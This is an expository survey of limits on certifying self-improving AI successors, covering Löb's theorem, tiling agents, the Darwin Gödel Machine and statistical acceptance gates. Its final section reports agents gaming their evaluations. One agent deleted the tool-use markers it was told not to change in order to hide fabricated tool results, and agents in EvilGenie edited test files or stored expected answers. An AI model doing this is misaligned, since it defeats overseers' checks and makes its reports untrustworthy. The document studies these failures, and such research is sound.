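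The added step might take up less than a kilobyte, so the size of q is not the obstacle. The same construction works with any program in place of r. A procedure that could decide for every such q whether it beats p would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply this to successors in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They give each program a score that depends only on its outputs, and fix a threshold that some programs reach and others don't. No procedure that always halts can then decide for every possible successor whether it reaches the threshold. The limit that Moser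 and colleagues proved for one simple score therefore holds for every score of this kind.

The proof again uses the halting problem. Suppose that a program g reaches the threshold and a program that never outputs anything does not. For any program r, build a successor that runs r first and, if r halts, does whatever g does. This successor reaches the threshold if r halts and fails if r runs forever, so judging it correctly means deciding whether r halts. (If the silent program reaches the threshold, the same construction works with a g that fails.)

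Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that a program of the kind they study can turn itself into any other program in finitely many steps, so a judge that considers only the successors such a program could reach rules out no candidates. They conclude that foresight is incomplete even though self-modification is, in principle, complete.

This limit applies to judging all programs at once, which a predecessor rarely has to do. It writes its own candidates and can write them so that a proof is easy to find. In the example, p could leave out the useless first step and propose ordinary merge sort, which it can certify. The agents that Ye and colleagues tested worked this way, writing each faster function together with its proof. Yampolskiy notes that a proof applies only to particular source code, so p needs a new one after each change, but suspects that re-proving slightly modified code is easier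 than starting over. Rice's theorem still guarantees that p will miss some improvements, and nobody knows how valuable those are.

### Trusting a successor that relies on proofs

Some successors are harder to certify because they will act on their own proofs. Suppose q will run a chemical plant and will open a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. Before handing over control, p tries to prove in T that q will never open a valve when doing so is unsafe.

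By reading q's code, p can prove that q opens valve 7 only if T proves that opening it is safe. p must still get from "T proves that opening valve 7 is safe" to "opening valve 7 is safe". Löb's theorem blocks this step, even though p relies on T too. As *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* explains, Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T already proves S.

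The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let T′ be T with the added axiom "S is false". Then T′ proves that T does not prove S. Adding "S is false" to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves S, so T′ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

So p can prove that q's decision about valve 7 is safe only if p could have proved, without considering q, that opening the valve is safe. To prove that everything q might do is safe, p would have to work through all of q's decisions in advance, and q would then be of little use. The opposite requirement is that a program should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this the Vingean principle, a term taken from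 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

Unlike Chaitin's limit, this obstacle does not depend on length and has no numerical threshold. It arises even if q is an exact copy of p. It does not apply to merge sort, because merge sort does not search for proofs. Adding an axiom that every action T proves safe is in fact safe would let p approve q. Like adding a consistency axiom, this would hardly change L_T.

### Partial remedies

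With such an axiom, p relies on a stronger system than q does, so a stack of these axioms runs out after finitely many generations, as the consistency axioms did.

A program could instead check only that q acts solely on proofs in T, just as p does, without trying to prove that the resulting actions are safe. Anyone who already trusts T can then trust the whole line of successors. But no successor can use a better formal system than T, because its predecessor would reject it.

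Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes a technique that adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Under a simplified version of the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the enlarged system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

Suppose q acts only when the enlarged system proves "there will be no accident in the next κ steps". From the new axioms, p can conclude that there will be no accident in the first κ − 1 steps after q takes over. If p also proves that the handover step is safe, it has proved that all κ steps are safe. This is the same standard that q uses, so every generation can use the same system without losing strength.

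The drawback is that p can never determine the value of κ. The new axioms hold trivially when κ is 0, so the enlarged system cannot prove that κ is greater than 0. Any conclusion it can prove that doesn't mention κ could therefore be proved without the new axioms. Someone outside the system who accepts the axioms for every value of κ can conclude that the line will never have an accident, but p cannot use them to prove outright that q is safe for even one step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the underlying problem as only partly solved.

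Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They prove that one such agent, which chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not, for instance, on the language it is written in. But choosing all its responses in advance violates the Vingean principle.

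Demski and colleagues need a further assumption for an agent that chooses one action at a time. They assume that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in it must also look at least as good to the agent. They acknowledge that the result rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* reports that there was still no fully satisfactory solution in 2026.

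### When a learned solver can replace its teacher

Premise 1 of the argument against certification is that certifying q means proving something about it in T. If a small, known risk of error is acceptable, a statistical test may be enough. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) compares the two standards in an experiment where a solver learns from a teacher and then replaces it.

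The teacher has a hidden rule that selects some of the bits in a number. The teacher answers 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the numbers have three bits and the rule selects the two lowest. The solver asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), and the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the highest bit gives the same three answers but a different answer for the number 1, so the solver cannot yet know which rule is right.

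The third question added no information, because the answer about 6 follows from the answers about 3 and 5. Asking about 1 instead would have determined the rule and therefore the answer for every input. In general, d well-chosen questions are enough for numbers with d bits, and Lu proves that no deterministic learner can always learn the rule with fewer.

In the experiments, the numbers had 8, 12 or 16 bits, with 200 tasks for each length. In the hardest setting, 99 percent of the inputs came from a restricted quarter of all possible numbers. The other 1 percent came from the full range. Lu compared several rules for deciding when to remove the teacher, including these three:

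| Rule | Tasks in which it removed the teacher | Average number of answers used | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 90.67% | 953 | Error rate of at most 2% |
| Exact, using random inputs | 4.83% | 47 | Correct on every input |
| Exact, using chosen questions | 100% | 12 | Correct on every input |

The statistical rule freezes the solver and tests it on 252 new inputs. If the solver makes no mistakes, it replaces the teacher. Otherwise it learns more and is tested again, for up to eight checks in total. A solver with an error rate above 2 percent has at most a 0.98²⁵² chance, or about 0.6 percent, of passing a single check. Over eight checks, the chance of wrongly removing the teacher stays below 5 percent, and this never happened in the 600 tasks.

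Many of these solvers were still wrong about some inputs. Two different rules of this kind disagree on exactly half of all numbers, so a solver that has the common inputs right but has the wrong rule fails on half of the remaining 1 percent. Its error rate is 0.5 percent, well within the target. The exact rule has to wait for the rare inputs that would expose the mistake, and its questions usually ran out before they appeared.

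The comparison makes exact certification look harder than it is, because the exact rule could use at most four answers per bit, while the statistical rule used about twenty times as many in total. By a rough calculation, the exact rule would have finished in about 98 percent of the tasks with 953 random inputs. The statistical rule's real advantage is that it requires no knowledge of how the teacher's rule works, whereas both exact rules depend on the knowledge that the teacher's rule selects bits.

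Lu shows that this kind of knowledge is not always available. For example, suppose a program takes a number n and outputs 1 if another program r halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether it ever outputs 1 means knowing whether r halts. So no procedure can find, for every program, which questions would settle everything about it, although people can often do so for a particular program.

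Less careful tests can give badly wrong results. In an easier setting, where 10 percent of the inputs came from the full range, Lu also tried removing the teacher once the solver's predictions had stopped changing. In 193 of 600 tasks, the resulting solver had an error rate above 2 percent. A solver that was right only on the common inputs failed on 5 percent of all inputs in this setting, but its predictions could be perfectly stable.

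### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system that replaces proofs with tests is the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after the original Gödel machine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool that seems certain to help a programming agent may confuse it instead, because the tool's effect depends on how the agent's language model was trained.

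The machine starts with one programming agent, which consists of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. In each round, the machine picks an agent from an archive, preferring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, creating a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.

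After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On a second collection, Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new agents had better tools for editing files, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best one. Most of the gain carried over when the researchers replaced the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the machine had not used during its search, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5 percent.

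However, the scores used to select agents were too high. The best agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 percent of the full collection. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that were lucky or that happen to suit those particular tasks.

The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent contained two such drops in score, and a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended the line at the first. The machine did worse in a comparison where it kept no archive and always modified its latest version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which extends this approach by guiding its search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a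 group.

### Bounding the chance of a bad change

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no guaranteed limit on how often it mistakes a worse agent for a better one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a rule that limits the chance of ever accepting a successor no better than its predecessor. This limit, say 5 percent, applies to the whole line of successors.

The test works like a series of bets. In one version, the gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has on each random task. It wins the stake if only q succeeds, loses it if only p succeeds, and neither wins nor loses in a tie. The gate accepts q if the money reaches a set target, such as 40 units. When q is no better than p, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40.

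The target rises with each attempt so that the limit on risk covers the whole line. For a total risk of 5 percent, the target can be 40 units for the first attempt, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. The chances of error, 1/40 + 1/120 + ..., never add up to more than 5 percent. Ten wins in a row are enough to pass on the first attempt, but the tenth attempt takes nineteen.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a numerical program that had to choose how finely to divide its calculations. A gate that relied on eight sample tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. The statistical gate did so in none, and its final programs solved slightly more tasks (77.7 percent instead of 75.8), but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate with a fixed 5 percent risk per attempt did just as well, though it offers no guarantee for the whole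 line of successors.

They also applied the gate to an image classifier. After further training, a new version was right on 3,941 test draws where the old one was wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old one was right, so the gate accepted it. The next version had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it was right on only 401 draws where the previous version was wrong, and wrong on 405 where the previous version was right, so the gate kept the previous version.

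The guarantee can also stop a line of programs from changing, which resembles the conclusion of the argument against certification. Suppose the evidence from one attempt can never favour "q is better" over "q is no better" by more than some factor B. The chance of accepting the successor is then at most B times the risk allowed for that attempt. Since the allowed risks add up to at most 5 percent, the expected number of acceptances over the whole line is at most 0.05 × B. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a line almost certainly stops changing at some point, however many good successors it tries. This happens because the error budget is fixed, and the gate can avoid it by collecting more evidence on later attempts.

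*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the guarantee by limiting the expected share of accepted updates that are worse by more than a chosen tolerance. Each accepted update then allows more risk in later updates, so the gate does not become as strict over time.

They tested this gate, called TRUST, on agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. Across six combinations of tasks and language models, a simple gate accepted every apparent improvement, and 45.59 percent of the updates it accepted were mistakes. For TRUST, the figure was 2.78 percent. The average final gains were closer, at 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 with the simple gate, which did better in two of the six combinations. Two stricter gates based on the earlier work of Wu and colleagues together accepted only three updates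 across all the runs.

Gao and colleagues prove a much weaker result than they observed. With their settings, the theorem allows up to 30 percent of accepted updates to be worse by 10 percentage points or more. It doesn't count smaller losses, which could add up over many updates. The theorem also assumes a limit on how misleading it is to reuse the same test tasks in later rounds, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right limit from data.

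### What tests miss

All these guarantees are about average performance on a particular mix of tasks. Suppose q gives a wrong answer on one input in a million. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1 percent chance of revealing this. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below one in a million, p would need about three million tests without a failure. No number of random tests could show that the rate is zero. The test results also no longer apply if the tasks change, or if someone looks for inputs on which q fails.

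A high score can also mislead if the successor has found a way around the test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a tool and made up the results. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool. A checking program then looked for copies of the markers in the model's own text.

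One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checking program had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so ranking by score would have placed it below the first. The checking program was hidden from the agents, and the researchers found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

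Keeping some tests secret may not help much in detecting cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for instance by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. Adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while a language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting clear cases.

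Proof would not have solved this problem either. T could have proved that the agent without markers would get a perfect score, since that was true. A certificate is only as useful as the property it establishes. A requirement that the new program give the same output as the old one on every input is much harder to cheat on than a score.

The successor must also be unable to alter the test. Wu and colleagues assume that no candidate can change the scoring program, the test data or the record of how much risk the gate has used up. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no rule written into a fully self-modifying program is permanent, because some sequence of changes removes it. They conclude that something outside the program has to enforce any rule that must never change. In the experiment with the markers, the checking program was outside the agent, but it relied on markers that the agent's code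 produced.
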